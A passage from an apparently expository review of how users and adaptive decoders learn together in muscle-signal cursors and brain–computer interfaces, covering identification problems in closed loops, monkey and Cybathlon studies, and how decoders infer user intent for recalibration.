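With both penalties at 0.01, each side's effort is about 0.995 and the cursor lands at 0.99. If the designers quadruple the decoder's penalty to 0.04, its effort falls to 0.7 and the person's rises to 1.4, but the cursor still lands at 0.98. The person makes 40 percent more effort for almost the same result, though their goal and their dislike of effort haven't changed. An engineer who watched only the tracking error would hardly notice this shift in effort.

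Real volunteers did not follow the model exactly. With the weaker penalty, which gives the decoder stronger weights, the cursor moved faster on average. Some people reduced their effort and kept roughly the same speed, others maintained their effort and let the cursor move faster, and some changed both. Madduri sorted people into these groups by eye and suggests that the groups may reflect personal preferences. If so, the penalty revealed a difference in preferences that was probably there already. This does not show that anyone's preferences shifted, which would require evidence that the same person came to value speed or rest differently.

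Burden, one of the study's senior authors, contrasts devices that adapt to people with devices that require people to adapt (Gillam). The penalty results suggest that one device can do both. The decoder learned each volunteer's signals, and the penalty the experimenters chose influenced how much of the work the volunteer did. Burden thinks this could be useful in rehabilitation, where an interface could elicit muscle activity that patients find hard to produce when asked.

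### Could a fixed user appear to change?

Much of this evidence depends on the estimated encoders, which may shift simply because a decoder update changes the situations the volunteer meets. In a June 2026 note, Waggoner concludes that the experiment shows how the person and the machine behave together, but not what changed inside the person.

He supports this with a theorem: two different histories of user behaviour can produce the same sequence of estimated encoders. The proof compares two imaginary users. One follows a fixed linear policy, $u=E^{*}x$, where $x$ stands for the situation on the screen. The other follows a changing policy, $u=(E^{*}+\Delta)x$, and the proof chooses the changes $\Delta$ so that they cancel within every window of data:

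$$\sum_{s}\Delta_s\,x_s x_s^{\top}=0$$

Regression then returns $E^{*}$ for both users. The mathematics is correct, but $\Delta$ cancels only under special conditions. If $\Delta$ is constant within a window, the situations must be collinear, meaning that some task variables are exact linear combinations of the others. This is unlikely with an unpredictable target and 1,200 samples per window. Without collinearity, $\Delta$ can cancel only if the policy varies within the window. For example, a user might respond 10 percent too strongly for ten seconds and 10 percent too weakly for the next ten, in similar situations. Regression would then return the average response, which is a fair summary of those 20 seconds.

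The construction also shows how a changing user can look fixed, but the main worry about the Washington results is the opposite, that a fixed user might look as if they were changing. In Waggoner's own proof, regression recovers the fixed user's policy correctly in every window. Adding noise would not alter this on average, as long as the noise was independent of the situations. For a linear policy, a new mix of situations makes the estimate more or less precise but does not bias it.

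People do not respond linearly, however, so Waggoner's concern is a serious one. Suppose a volunteer pushes with one unit of force per centimetre of error up to 5 centimetres, and no harder beyond that. While the decoder is poor and errors are around 10 centimetres in either direction, regression estimates the volunteer's response at 0.5 units per centimetre. Once the decoder improves and errors shrink to 4 centimetres, the estimate rises to 1, even though the volunteer has followed the same rule throughout.

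Delay creates a similar problem. People react to what they saw a fraction of a second ago, but the regression uses what is on the screen now. How well the current screen stands in for the earlier one depends on how quickly errors grow and shrink, which the decoder affects.

Noise that persists over time is another source of error. A tremor that lasts half a second moves the cursor and changes the error on the screen. The regression may then treat that change as the cause of the tremor. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) has students fit models to 10,000 samples from a simple feedback loop. A model with the right structure but no description of the noise differs greatly from the true system, while one that includes the noise comes very close. To avoid this problem, the course text also describes predicting the system's input from an outside reference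 signal alone, then using the prediction in place of the measured input. The path of the red target might serve as such a reference in the cursor task, because the volunteer can't influence it.

The choice of task variables adds a difficulty that Waggoner does not discuss. One variable is the velocity error, $\dot\tau-\dot y$. The cursor's velocity is the decoder's output, $\dot y=Du$, so subtracting the velocity error from the target's velocity gives $Du$, whatever the volunteer does. If each muscle sample were matched with the cursor velocity it produced, regression would have to return an encoder in which $D$ times the target-velocity columns is exactly 1 in each direction and $D$ times the target-position columns is 0. Those are Madduri's conditions for perfect tracking, and the estimated encoder would meet them even if the volunteer tracked badly.

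That can't have happened exactly, because the rebuilt signals would then have reproduced the cursor's velocity perfectly, and the reported $R^2$ was 0.75. A small offset in time between the recordings could weaken the link. But muscle activity changes little from one sixtieth of a second to the next, so some of the effect may remain. This effect would also tend to make encoders look larger whenever decoders are smaller, which is what Madduri found when she raised the penalty. The finding is still plausible, since a weaker decoder needs more muscle activity to produce the same movement. The average strength of the muscle signals would be a safer measure of effort, because it needs no regression.

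Changes to the decoder can help as well as confuse. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the example of a system with two unknown numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$y(t)+a\,y(t-1)=b\,u(t-1)+\text{noise}$$

If a controller always sets $u=g\,y$, the data depend only on $bg-a$, so infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit equally well, even when $g$ is known. Switching between two values of $g$ gives two such combinations, which are enough to solve for $a$ and $b$. In the cursor task, the person is the unknown system and the decoder is the controller, so each decoder update acts as a switch. But the calculation requires the person to stay the same across the switch, and researchers are trying to find out whether they do.

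Waggoner's theorem is therefore a weaker objection than the related practical problems, but he is right to advise interpreting the encoder results as facts about the joint system. The comparison between the two blocks is more reliable because it uses only the tracking error.

### Freezing the machine

The most direct way to isolate the person's learning is to freeze the decoder, because any further drop in errors can't come from better software. Every condition in the Washington experiment used an adapting decoder, so a frozen condition would be a natural addition. The freeze would probably have to start partway through a trial, because the decoder's random starting weights may be too poor to practise with.

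*Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, another study of training for the Cybathlon, warns that frequent recalibration can hide what the user has learned. The users in *The Cybathlon BCI race* had only two recalibrations each, so they did most of their practice with a fixed decoder. This makes their own learning a more likely explanation for the steady fall in their race times.

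Freezing does not show how the person would learn from a machine that keeps moving. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that retraining a decoder completely every day disrupts users' learning, whereas occasional adjustments allow them to develop skill much as they would with a fixed decoder. Someone who improves steadily with frozen software might make little progress if engineers rebuilt it every morning. (In theory freezing need not cost performance, since Merel and colleagues show that under their assumptions co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder.)

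Fatigue, sweat under the electrodes and a shift in posture can also alter results while the software stays the same. Reloading an old decoder now and then helps detect such drift if the tests are short.

### Random probes

Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder. Software can generate these changes independently of what the volunteer does, so a consistent response to them must come from the volunteer. The machine that estimated people's slope in the mouse game relied on a similar idea.

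Researchers have used probes to study human balance for years because standing upright is also a closed loop, in which the body sways, the muscles correct it, and the correction causes more sway. In *Balance Asymmetry in Parkinson’s Disease and Its Contribution to Freezing of Gait*, researchers pushed participants mechanically to separate each leg's response from the movement it was correcting. In simulations for *Identification of the contribution of the ankle and hip joints*, a single perturbation gave biased estimates of how the ankles and hips work together, even when the noise was reduced. Two independent perturbations solved the problem. A cursor that moves in two directions would probably also need at least two kinds of probe.

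These methods assume that the person responds the same way throughout the test, and participants in the Parkinson's study were told not to change strategy. To track learning, researchers would have to repeat short rounds of probing and compare them. Each round must be long enough to give a precise estimate but short enough that the person barely changes during it. Probes that are too large will also disrupt the person's control of the cursor.

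There is some evidence that probing a person need not teach them much. Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, trained two monkeys to reach for targets while a device pushed their hands sideways. A predictable push produced new patterns of brain activity as the monkeys learned to resist it, but random pushes of similar strength, which gave them nothing to learn, did not. On some trials the device instead held the hand on a straight path and measured how hard the monkey pushed against it. This force indicated what the monkey had learned, and because the monkey saw no error to correct, the measurement gave it little reason to change.

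Outside perturbation is not always necessary. *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance* recovers a model of balance from natural sway, using a method designed to handle unknown noise inside the body. But the method assumes that the person's behaviour is linear, and learners often behave nonlinearly.

Even a perfect probe measures only how a person responds, not why. A volunteer who corrects errors less strongly than last week may have found a more efficient technique, or may care less about accuracy. To find out which, researchers could offer a bonus for accuracy and see whether it returns to its earlier level, or ask the volunteer to choose between settings that trade accuracy against effort.

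### Washout periods

In a washout period, researchers remove the altered mapping and let people return to their usual behaviour. The first few movements are the most informative. Someone who has learned to aim left of a target to cancel a rotation will keep aiming left for a while after the rotation is removed, and will miss on that side. Participants in the study by Rezaei and colleagues showed these after-effects, which are good evidence that the person has changed, because the machine is back to normal by then.

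But a washout does not erase all of a person's training. Sun and colleagues trained monkeys to reach against a sideways push, then let them practise without it until their reaches looked as they had before training. Part of the brain activity that precedes a movement had also returned to its old pattern, but another part had not, and the monkeys learned the push faster the second time.

Using a washed-out volunteer to fill the missing cell of the table would therefore tend to overstate the machine's contribution. Suppose the new decoder gives this volunteer an error of 11, where a truly untrained user would have had 14. The researchers would credit the decoder with reducing the error by 9 points instead of 6, when three of those points came from skill the volunteer had kept.

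### Comparison groups outside the loop

Researchers could make the missing comparison by recruiting people who have never used a decoder and randomly assigning some to practise with an adaptive one, while the rest practise for the same time with a frozen one or not at all. Everyone would then get a new decoder fitted by the same short procedure, so nobody would have to use one fitted to someone else's arm. A difference between the groups' scores would show how practice with the adaptive decoder had changed people.

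Another group could use a decoder that replays the updates from someone else's session, so it would change over time but not respond to them. Comparing this group with people whose decoder did respond would help separate the effect of adapting to a changing decoder from the effect of the decoder learning from its user. The replayed updates would again be based on signals from another person's arm, so the researchers would first need to match people with similar signals or adjust for the poorer fit.

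Random assignment can show that a loop changes its users on average, but not how much a particular user has changed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the training. To estimate that, researchers need measurements from before the person first used the system. Random assignment also requires large groups, which are impractical with implanted devices. This is one reason the Washington team worked with muscle signals from the skin.

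Outside groups are especially useful when a loop may have changed people's standards of judgement. Freezing the machine doesn't restore its users' old standards, so they will rate its outputs by the new ones. People who have never used the system can rate the same outputs for comparison, and users can re-rate outputs they judged before the change. Newcomers are easy to find for a laboratory cursor, but once most people use a system, those who don't are likely to differ from users in other ways, so the best time to recruit a comparison group is before launch.

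## Brain–computer interfaces: what the user learns and what the decoder learns

Designers of a brain–computer interface can fix the decoder and leave all the learning to the user, keep refitting the decoder to the user's signals, or let both sides learn. Experiments with monkeys suggest that a brain can adapt substantially to a fixed decoder if it has enough time.

### A decoder that never changes

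Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, gave two monkeys a decoder and left it unchanged for up to 19 days. Each monkey first reached for eight targets with its arm while electrodes recorded neurons in its motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement. The decoder used linear regression to predict the angles of the shoulder and elbow from the neurons' firing. The researchers then restrained the arm and used the predicted angles to move a cursor. Earlier researchers had typically recorded a varying set of neurons and changed the decoder at the start of each day. Here the decoder used the same 15 neurons throughout for one monkey and the same 10 for the other.

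The cursor wandered at first. After day 8 the first monkey's performance held steady, and it steered accurately from the first minutes of each session, which suggests that it was recalling a skill rather than relearning it. Its neurons' preferred directions (the direction of movement for which each neuron fires most) also stabilized, with only one of the 15 changing significantly between days 9 and 19.

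The decoder did not even have to match the way the arm works. With a new set of 41 neurons in the same monkey, Ganguly and Carmena shuffled the decoder's weights so that it could no longer predict arm movements reliably. From the third day of practice to the eighth, the monkey still got 94 percent of trials right. (They report this test for one monkey only.)

The monkeys coped badly with a decoder that kept changing. When the researchers swapped a familiar decoder for a newly fitted one, performance dropped, even though the weights differed only slightly. It recovered quickly once they restored the old decoder. When they refitted the decoder every day, the neurons never settled into a stable pattern. Yet one monkey learned to use two decoders by practising with both every day, with different screen colours to tell them apart. By the fourth day it got at least 97 percent of trials right with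 each. Nine of its 15 neurons had different preferred directions under the two decoders. Daily refitting probably caused trouble because it replaced each decoder before the monkey had time to learn it.

In a commentary on the paper, Lebedev (2017) accepts that the monkeys learned the fixed decoder but doubts the account of what their neurons did. If a neuron fires at rate $N$ and the decoder gives it a weight of $a$ for horizontal position and $b$ for vertical position, then

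$$x=aN+\text{other neurons},\qquad y=bN+\text{other neurons}$$

Even if the neuron fires at random, comparing its firing with the cursor's position will make it appear tuned to the direction $(a,b)$, because the decoder pushes the cursor that way whenever the neuron fires. The decoder's weights can similarly bias the encoder estimates in the Washington cursor study. If neurons fire together, their apparent tunings also mix, so a change in their correlations can look like a change in each neuron's tuning.

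Ganguly and Carmena also measured tuning against the intended target, which does not depend on the decoder. This is of limited help, because once a monkey steers well, the cursor and the target lie in the same direction. Lebedev adds that the decoder used one second of past activity in ten steps, while the tuning analyses used windows of 0.2 and 2 seconds. He also thinks the monkeys might have been pressing against the arm restraint. Ganguly and Carmena report that neither animal moved its arm, but they did not publish muscle recordings that would show whether the monkeys were pressing. Even if all these objections are right, the monkeys' steering still improved with a frozen decoder.

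### What a brain can learn in a day

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested which decoders a monkey can learn within one session. They recorded about 90 channels of activity from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. Such channels do not vary independently (two neurons with a common input tend to rise and fall together, for example), so many conceivable patterns hardly ever occur. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few shared influences behind many measurements, they found ten dimensions that captured most of the habitual combinations. They call the space of these dimensions the intrinsic manifold, which amounts to the brain's existing repertoire of activity patterns.

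In a hypothetical example, a monkey has two neurons whose firing rates always rise and fall together, and a decoder moves the cursor right when both rise. If an engineer reverses the decoder, the monkey has to produce a familiar pattern at a different moment. If the engineer instead makes the cursor follow the difference between the two rates, the monkey needs a pattern it has never produced.

Sadtler and colleagues made both sorts of change. Each day the monkeys began with a decoder they could use easily, and after a few hundred trials the team switched to an altered one without warning. Some altered decoders assigned new cursor movements to the habitual combinations, and others required new combinations. The team made sure both sorts hurt performance equally at first. Over the next 400 to 600 trials, the monkeys regained good control when the habitual combinations were enough, but made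 little progress when they needed new ones, even though better control would have earned them more rewards. After the original decoder returned, they steered worse for a short time only if they had been able to learn the altered one, an after-effect like those seen in washout periods.

Several of the same researchers, including Sadtler and Oby, later studied how monkeys manage the easier switches. They found that the animals keep a fixed set of activity patterns and attach them to different movements, even though this is not the best solution available.

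*New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019) shows that, with more time, monkeys can learn to produce new neural activity patterns and that these patterns cause the new behaviour. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that this takes several days of training. The shuffled decoder probably also required unfamiliar combinations, and the monkey needed a few days to master it.

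There is less evidence from people. Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) worked with a tetraplegic participant who moved a cursor using neurons in the anterior intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan movements. They wanted a human volunteer partly because a monkey can't describe its strategy. When they altered the decoder, the participant learned to adjust the neurons' activity. But according to the review of neural plasticity, both people and animals struggle with decoders that read from the parietal cortex unless they can solve the problem by aiming away from the target to compensate.

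Because of these limits, a user who fails to follow a new decoder may want the same thing as before and be trying hard, but be unable to produce the required signals that day. Engineers who see no change in the user could easily mistake this for a lack of motivation.

### How engineers refit a decoder during use

For people with paralysis, the first decoder has typically come from open-loop training. *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia*, by Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues, describes how the user imagines controlling a cursor that a program is moving. Once the user takes control, they see the cursor's errors and start to correct them, which changes their signals and leaves the first decoder a little out of date.

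Refitting then works much as it does for the forearm cursor. Software estimates what the user was aiming for and moves the weights towards a new fit. *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* distinguishes systems that refit in blocks, between periods of practice, from systems that update while the user works.

A single channel is enough to show what refitting can achieve. Let $x$ be the movement that the user intends, with variance 1, and let the channel carry $y=ax+\text{noise}$, where $a$ is the strength of the user's signal and the noise has variance $c$. The decoder multiplies $y$ by a weight $f$. The weight with the smallest expected squared error, and that error, are

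$$f=\frac{a}{a^2+c},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{c}{a^2+c}$$

With $a=1$ and $c=1$, the weight is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. If the user learns to double the signal, the error falls to 0.25 with the old decoder and to 0.2 after refitting, so most of the improvement comes from the user. If the noise doubles, the error rises to 0.75, and refitting lowers it only to 0.67 because no choice of weight can recover lost information. If an electrode shifts and picks up a neighbouring neuron that responds in the opposite way, $a$ becomes −1, the cursor goes the wrong way and the error jumps to 2.5. Refitting flips the sign of the weight and returns the error to 0.5.

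Refitting is therefore most valuable when the recording has changed. The review *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* argues that devices for everyday use need continuous recalibration, since drift will otherwise erode the user's control. However, a refit based on a few seconds of data is noisy, and one based on a long stretch lags behind the user. Merel and colleagues point out that the lag can interfere with learning, because a user may try a new strategy and drop it before the decoder has caught up.

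In *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control* (2014), Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues tested whether a brain can still build a lasting skill while engineers adapt the decoder. They adapted it to give their subjects better control at the start and to compensate for changes in the recorded signals. The subjects improved and retained the skill. As they became skilled, their brains' ordinary movement circuits interfered less with their control of the device. The timing of their neurons' activity also changed, and the researchers conclude that the way the decoder adapted influenced the patterns the brain settled on.

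This seems to contradict Ganguly and Carmena, whose monkeys never settled when the decoder changed daily. The difference probably lies in how the decoders changed. Ganguly and Carmena refitted theirs from scratch each day to disturb the monkeys, while Orsborn and colleagues adapted theirs to help, which can leave much of a working decoder in place. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a simulation study, predicts that a brain will recover better from a decoder that requires activity patterns outside its repertoire if the software keeps tracking the new patterns as they form. An experiment with a brain–computer interface could test this directly.

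### Four pilots in a race

The Cybathlon, an international championship for people who use assistive devices, has produced some of the longest records of people and decoders learning together. In its brain–computer interface race, "pilots" steer a character or vehicle along a virtual track by sending the right mental command for each section. The pilots wear electrodes on the scalp, which pick up weaker and more blurred signals than electrodes in the brain.

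The two pilots in *The Cybathlon BCI race* trained for several months for the 2016 event. They imagined moving both hands or both feet, and the decoder distinguished the two by the strength of certain brain rhythms. One pilot's average race time fell from 139 seconds in his first four racing sessions to 117 in his last four, and the other's fell from 146 to 118. A character in the race finishes in 162 seconds if it receives no commands and in 54 with perfect control. The share of correct commands rose from 54 to 94 percent for the first pilot and from 82 to 97 percent for the second.

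The team recalibrated each pilot's decoder only twice, but it also changed the game's controls. The game needed three commands and the pilots could reliably produce two, so the team tried several ways of triggering the third. The first pilot suggested improvements, and the team settled on using two different commands in quick succession to produce the third. His last ten races with the previous controls averaged 130 seconds, and his first ten with the new ones averaged 112. That difference is nearly as large as his total improvement over the training period, so his race times are weak evidence that his brain signals got better.

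The recordings of those signals are stronger evidence. The researchers measured the distance between the rhythms for imagined hand and foot movements, relative to their usual spread. This separation grew gradually in both men and continued to grow after the last recalibration. Since the measure comes directly from the brain signals, a better decoder or easier controls can't raise it by themselves. The signals that improved were also among those the decoder used, as expected if feedback from the game was training them. The engineers' choice of which rhythms to decode had influenced which ones the pilots learned to control.

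The skill was not always dependable. The first pilot set the competition record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round but took 190 seconds in the final, where the brain pattern for imagined hand movements disappeared. The second pilot won gold. The researchers credit their emphasis on the user's learning and treat the rival teams, which had mostly concentrated on machine learning, as a rough control group. Every team had different pilots and equipment, so the comparison is weak evidence.

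Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training for the Cybathlon*, trained a pilot who won gold in 2019 and again in 2020. They recalibrated his decoder four times in the first two months, keeping the old signal features where they could to avoid abrupt changes. They would update it only if at least two of three things happened: his brain signals shifted, accuracy fell below 75 percent, or he reported difficulty. His own opinion therefore affected when the decoder changed. Between the two competitions he went almost a year without using any brain–computer interface, then resumed with the old decoder, which the team retuned once, in October 2020.

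Hehenberger, Kobler and colleagues (2021), a team from Graz, took nearly the opposite approach in *Long-Term Mutual Training for the CYBATHLON BCI Race With a Tetraplegic Pilot*. They retrained the decoder in each of 26 sessions over 14 months and let some of its settings adapt during sessions. Their pilot used four mental tasks, including singing in his head and doing subtraction. His accuracy rose from 46 to 53 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent, and his race times fell from 255 to 225 seconds. His brain patterns also became easier to tell apart, so frequent retraining did not stop him from learning. Each new decoder used data from the five previous sessions, which would have limited how much it changed at once.

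The medals are weak evidence that engineers should recalibrate rarely, because telling four mental tasks apart is harder than telling two apart, the pilots had different disabilities, and the 2016 race used a different game. To compare the two approaches properly, researchers would have to assign pilots at random to frequent or rare recalibration, and there are very few pilots.

### Can both learning beat one learning?

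Merel and colleagues analyze the same choice mathematically. At any moment in co-adaptation, the user has an encoder and the machine has a decoder. Among all possible pairs of encoder and decoder, some pair gives the smallest error. If engineers could calculate that pair in advance, they could install its decoder on the first day and let the user learn the matching encoder. Co-adaptation moves through the same set of pairs, so it can't reach a smaller error.

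A two-channel example shows how the loop can end somewhere worse. Suppose one channel has noise of variance 1 and the other 0.25, and the user can spread a total signal power of 1 between them. By the earlier formula, the best possible error is 0.5 using only the noisy channel and 0.2 using only the quiet one. If the user starts with only the noisy channel, the decoder learns to put no weight on the quiet one. Signals in the quiet channel then don't move the cursor, so the user has no reason to try them, and each refit leaves the weight at zero. Neither side can reduce the error by changing alone, so the loop stays at a Nash equilibrium with an error of 0.5.

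A designer who knew the noise levels could install a decoder that reads only the quiet channel. The user would begin with an error of 1.16, worse than if the cursor never moved, and reach 0.2 after learning to switch to that channel. In this example, co-adaptation also reaches 0.2 if the decoder starts with even a little weight on the quiet channel and both sides keep making best replies, because that channel's weight relative to the other quadruples each round.

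The result rests on several assumptions:

- The designers know the user's objective, here a small average squared error, and the user shares it.
- They know which encoders the user can learn. Merel and colleagues assume linear ones that do not stray too far from the natural correlations between neurons.
- The decoder is a steady-state Kalman filter, which adds a weighted reading of the current signals to a weighted copy of its previous estimate.
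- The noise and the typical movements in the task are known and stay the same.
- The calculation finds the best pair, and the user manages to learn their half of it.

Merel and colleagues argue that adaptive decoders depend on similar assumptions without stating them. To test whether people could learn a calculated decoder, they had four able-bodied volunteers steer a cursor left and right with body movements, which a camera system turned into simulated neural signals. In one version, moving the right hand sideways drove a noisy channel and moving it up and down drove a less noisy one. The calculated decoder relied mainly on the vertical movement, though people naturally move a hand sideways to move a cursor sideways. After a few minutes of free practice, the volunteers generally hit more targets with calculated decoders than with ones fitted to their natural movements. This shows that people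 can learn an unnatural decoder quickly in a simple task. But both kinds of decoder were fixed, so the experiment did not compare a calculated decoder with co-adaptation.

*Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* appears to prove the contrary, that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder. Its theorem says that this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $T$ steps if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t+\ell M_T\sqrt{2T\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}<\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

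Here $L_t$ is the user's loss at step $t$ with the changing decoder, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the smallest loss one would expect at that step with the fixed one. The middle term allows for chance, and it grows with $\ell$, the most that one changed output can alter the total loss, and with $M_T$, which measures how strongly later outputs depend on earlier ones. The changing decoder outperforms the fixed one if its losses are lower by more than chance is likely to explain. That is close to true by definition, and the paper acknowledges that designers generally don't know $\varepsilon_t$.

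The proof also has a gap. It bounds the effect of chance for each encoder separately, then applies that bound to whichever encoder turns out best in hindsight. That step requires a bound that holds for all the encoders at once.

Even if someone repaired the proof, the two results would be compatible. The theorem compares co-adaptation with any given fixed decoder, which may be a poor one, while Merel and colleagues compare it with the best. It also assumes much less. The machine need not know what the user intends or how the user weighs errors. The possible outputs only have to form a countable set, such as the letters on a keyboard, and a single changed output can have only a limited effect on the loss. (The paper describes Merel and colleagues as having shown that co-adaptation is at least as good as a fixed decoder, which is their result the wrong way round.)

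The assumption that the noise and the recordings stay the same is the one most likely to fail in practice. If an electrode shifts to a neuron that responds the opposite way, no single decoder suits it both before and after the shift. Merel and colleagues accept that a complete system would need a way to track slow changes like this. Their result gives good reason to doubt that constant refitting helps a user learn, but it doesn't justify leaving a decoder unchanged when the signals have drifted.

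### New means to a given goal

In all of these tasks, the users' neural activity changed and, where engineers allowed it, so did the decoder's weights. The users found new ways to reach goals that other people had set. The monkeys got juice for holding the cursor on a target, and the Cybathlon's organisers decided what counted as a fast race. None of the studies measured whether the users came to want something different, which would have been hard to see with goals this fixed. The pilots had some say over the machine, mostly by talking to the engineers. The 2016 pilot's controls improved because of his suggestions, which no decoder could have extracted from his brain rhythms.

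The monkeys in Ganguly and Carmena's experiment quickly regained control when the researchers reloaded the old decoder, but their brains may not have fully returned to their earlier state. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after a user learns a new task through a brain–computer interface, the neural activity used for a familiar task remains better suited to the new task than it was before. They call this a memory trace. It doesn't necessarily make the familiar task harder, so someone who measured only the user's performance with the old decoder could miss it.

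## How a decoder decides what its user wants

In most of these experiments the researchers put a target on the screen, so they knew where the user was supposed to aim, but someone who answers email through an implant picks their own targets. A decoder that keeps refitting itself still needs training labels, which pair each moment of brain activity with the movement or word the user wanted. With a healthy monkey, engineers can use its recorded arm movements as labels. A paralysed person makes no such movements, so the designers supply a guess at the intention, like the gap-closing velocity in the forearm cursor task, and the software trains on that guess as if it were correct.

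### Straight to the target

The simplest guess is that the user always wants to move straight to the displayed target. Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, based a method called ReFIT on this guess. A monkey first reached with its own arm, and those movements trained a first decoder. The monkey then steered a cursor with that decoder, and the software replaced the recorded cursor velocities with its estimate of the intended ones before retraining. If the cursor had moved upward while the target lay to the right, the software changed the movement to one to the right at the same speed. Once the cursor was inside the target, the software set the velocity to zero. The method needs the target's location only for retraining, and *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* explains,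 for a version that controls a virtual hand, that the decoder has no access to it during use.

According to Stanford Bio-X, ReFIT doubled the performance of existing algorithms. The labels may not account for all of this gain, because the method also changed the decoding formula. In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (2015), Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues adapted the system for two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Two of the three participants in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* also used decoders trained on the same assumption about what the user intends.

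The guess is often wrong as a description of movement. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* notes that the labels point straight at the target even where the monkey's real arm took a curved path. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. In *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, a decoder performed better when its labels came from a model of how a person would control the cursor, including how fast they would want to go. But *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* states that different definitions of intent lead to the same decoding accuracy. Both could be right. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* points out that the decoder that best predicts intended movements in a recording is not always the one that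 people steer best with.

### An expert in the user's place

A straight line to the target makes sense for a cursor, but it does not specify how each of an arm's many joints should move. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*, replace the straight line with an "oracle", a program that is given the goal and calculates the best next movement from wherever the arm is. The decoder receives only the brain activity and the arm's current state, and it learns to imitate the oracle. After each reach, the software adds the new pairs of brain activity and oracle movements to the data already collected and updates the decoder. The straight line is a special case, the movement an oracle calculates for a simple cursor task.

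Early in training the decoder is poor, so the oracle can help with the steering:

$$\text{movement}=\beta\times\text{oracle's movement}+(1-\beta)\times\text{decoder's movement}$$

The designers reduce $\beta$ to zero as the decoder improves. The early assistance spares the user some frustration but makes early success hard to interpret, because with $\beta$ at 0.8, the arm would move toward the goal at 80 percent of the oracle's speed even if the decoder produced no output.

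Merel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with 26 independent ways to move, and proved limits on how far the decoder's performance can fall short of the oracle's during training. They used the oracle as the benchmark because the user's true intention is unavailable. If the oracle has the wrong goal, a decoder can stay within those limits and still fail its user. The researchers assume that the user has understood and accepted the task, which is reasonable in a laboratory.

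### Inferring the target from the cursor's path

At home, users have no set task, and their brain signals drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, examined 73 sessions with one participant over five years. After one to two weeks, an old decoder typically had a constant error about 79 percent as strong as the user's hardest push, which made control almost impossible. The standard remedy is for the user to stop what they are doing and move the cursor to set targets for a while.

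Their alternative infers the targets from the cursor's movements. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something unseen that changes over time and leaves noisy traces. Here that is the user's target, which can be in any of 400 squares on the screen. In the model, every 20 milliseconds the target stays put with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to any other square with equal probability. The cursor tends to head towards the target, but its direction varies more when it is close. From a stretch of past movement, the software calculates the most probable sequence of targets. It then labels each moment with the direction from the cursor to the inferred target and refits the decoder, giving more weight to more probable labels.

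These numbers make the model slow to switch to a new target. The cursor's path has to favour a particular new square by about 400,000 to 1 to outweigh the assumption that the target has not changed. The model multiplies the odds from successive readings, so about a second of readings that each favour the new square by only 1.3 to 1 is enough. The software will probably label a user's brief detour towards something else as a clumsy movement towards the old target.

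Wilson and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated user whose signals drifted at the rate they had measured. After 60 days, a decoder fitted on the first day needed 9.6 seconds per target. A decoder recalibrated daily with inferred targets needed 1.5 seconds, about the same as one recalibrated with the true targets. Recalibrating only once, at the end of the 60 days, helped little: the decoder still needed 7.9 seconds, because the old decoder's output was by then too poor to infer where the user was heading.

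The inferred labels worked even when the researchers started with a badly misaligned decoder. They attribute this to the user, who sees the cursor going wrong and corrects it. As long as control is good enough for the user to reach the target eventually, the corrected path shows which target they meant. On old recordings, where nobody could respond to the new errors, the same method failed when the drift was large.

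The human test lasted 28 days. The participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, steered to random targets using three decoders in turn. The one using inferred targets consistently beat a decoder with fixed weights and another that realigned new brain activity with old patterns. With the fixed decoder, he took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, probably because his brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

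The researchers had still chosen the targets, even though the software did not use their locations for retraining. To study free use, Wilson and colleagues recorded a second man writing email, browsing the web and reading e-books. They trained decoders on the targets inferred from these recordings and tested them on recordings with known targets. With enough data, these decoders performed almost as well as ones trained on the true targets. Giving more weight to high-probability labels had improved results with the first man's data but worsened them with the second man's, possibly because people reading or browsing often break the model's assumptions, which makes a high probability a less reliable sign that a label is correct.

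### Filling in words

A language model contains much richer assumptions about what people are likely to want. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) describes a system that turns a person's brain activity into text as they attempt to write by hand. A language model corrects errors in the text, and the system uses the corrected version as the label for the brain activity behind it. One participant used the system over 403 days without stopping for recalibration, and its accuracy held at about 94 percent. That is a strong result for stability, but an average can hide where the errors fall. If most of them are in names and unusual words, the user may lose the parts of a message that a listener is least able to guess.

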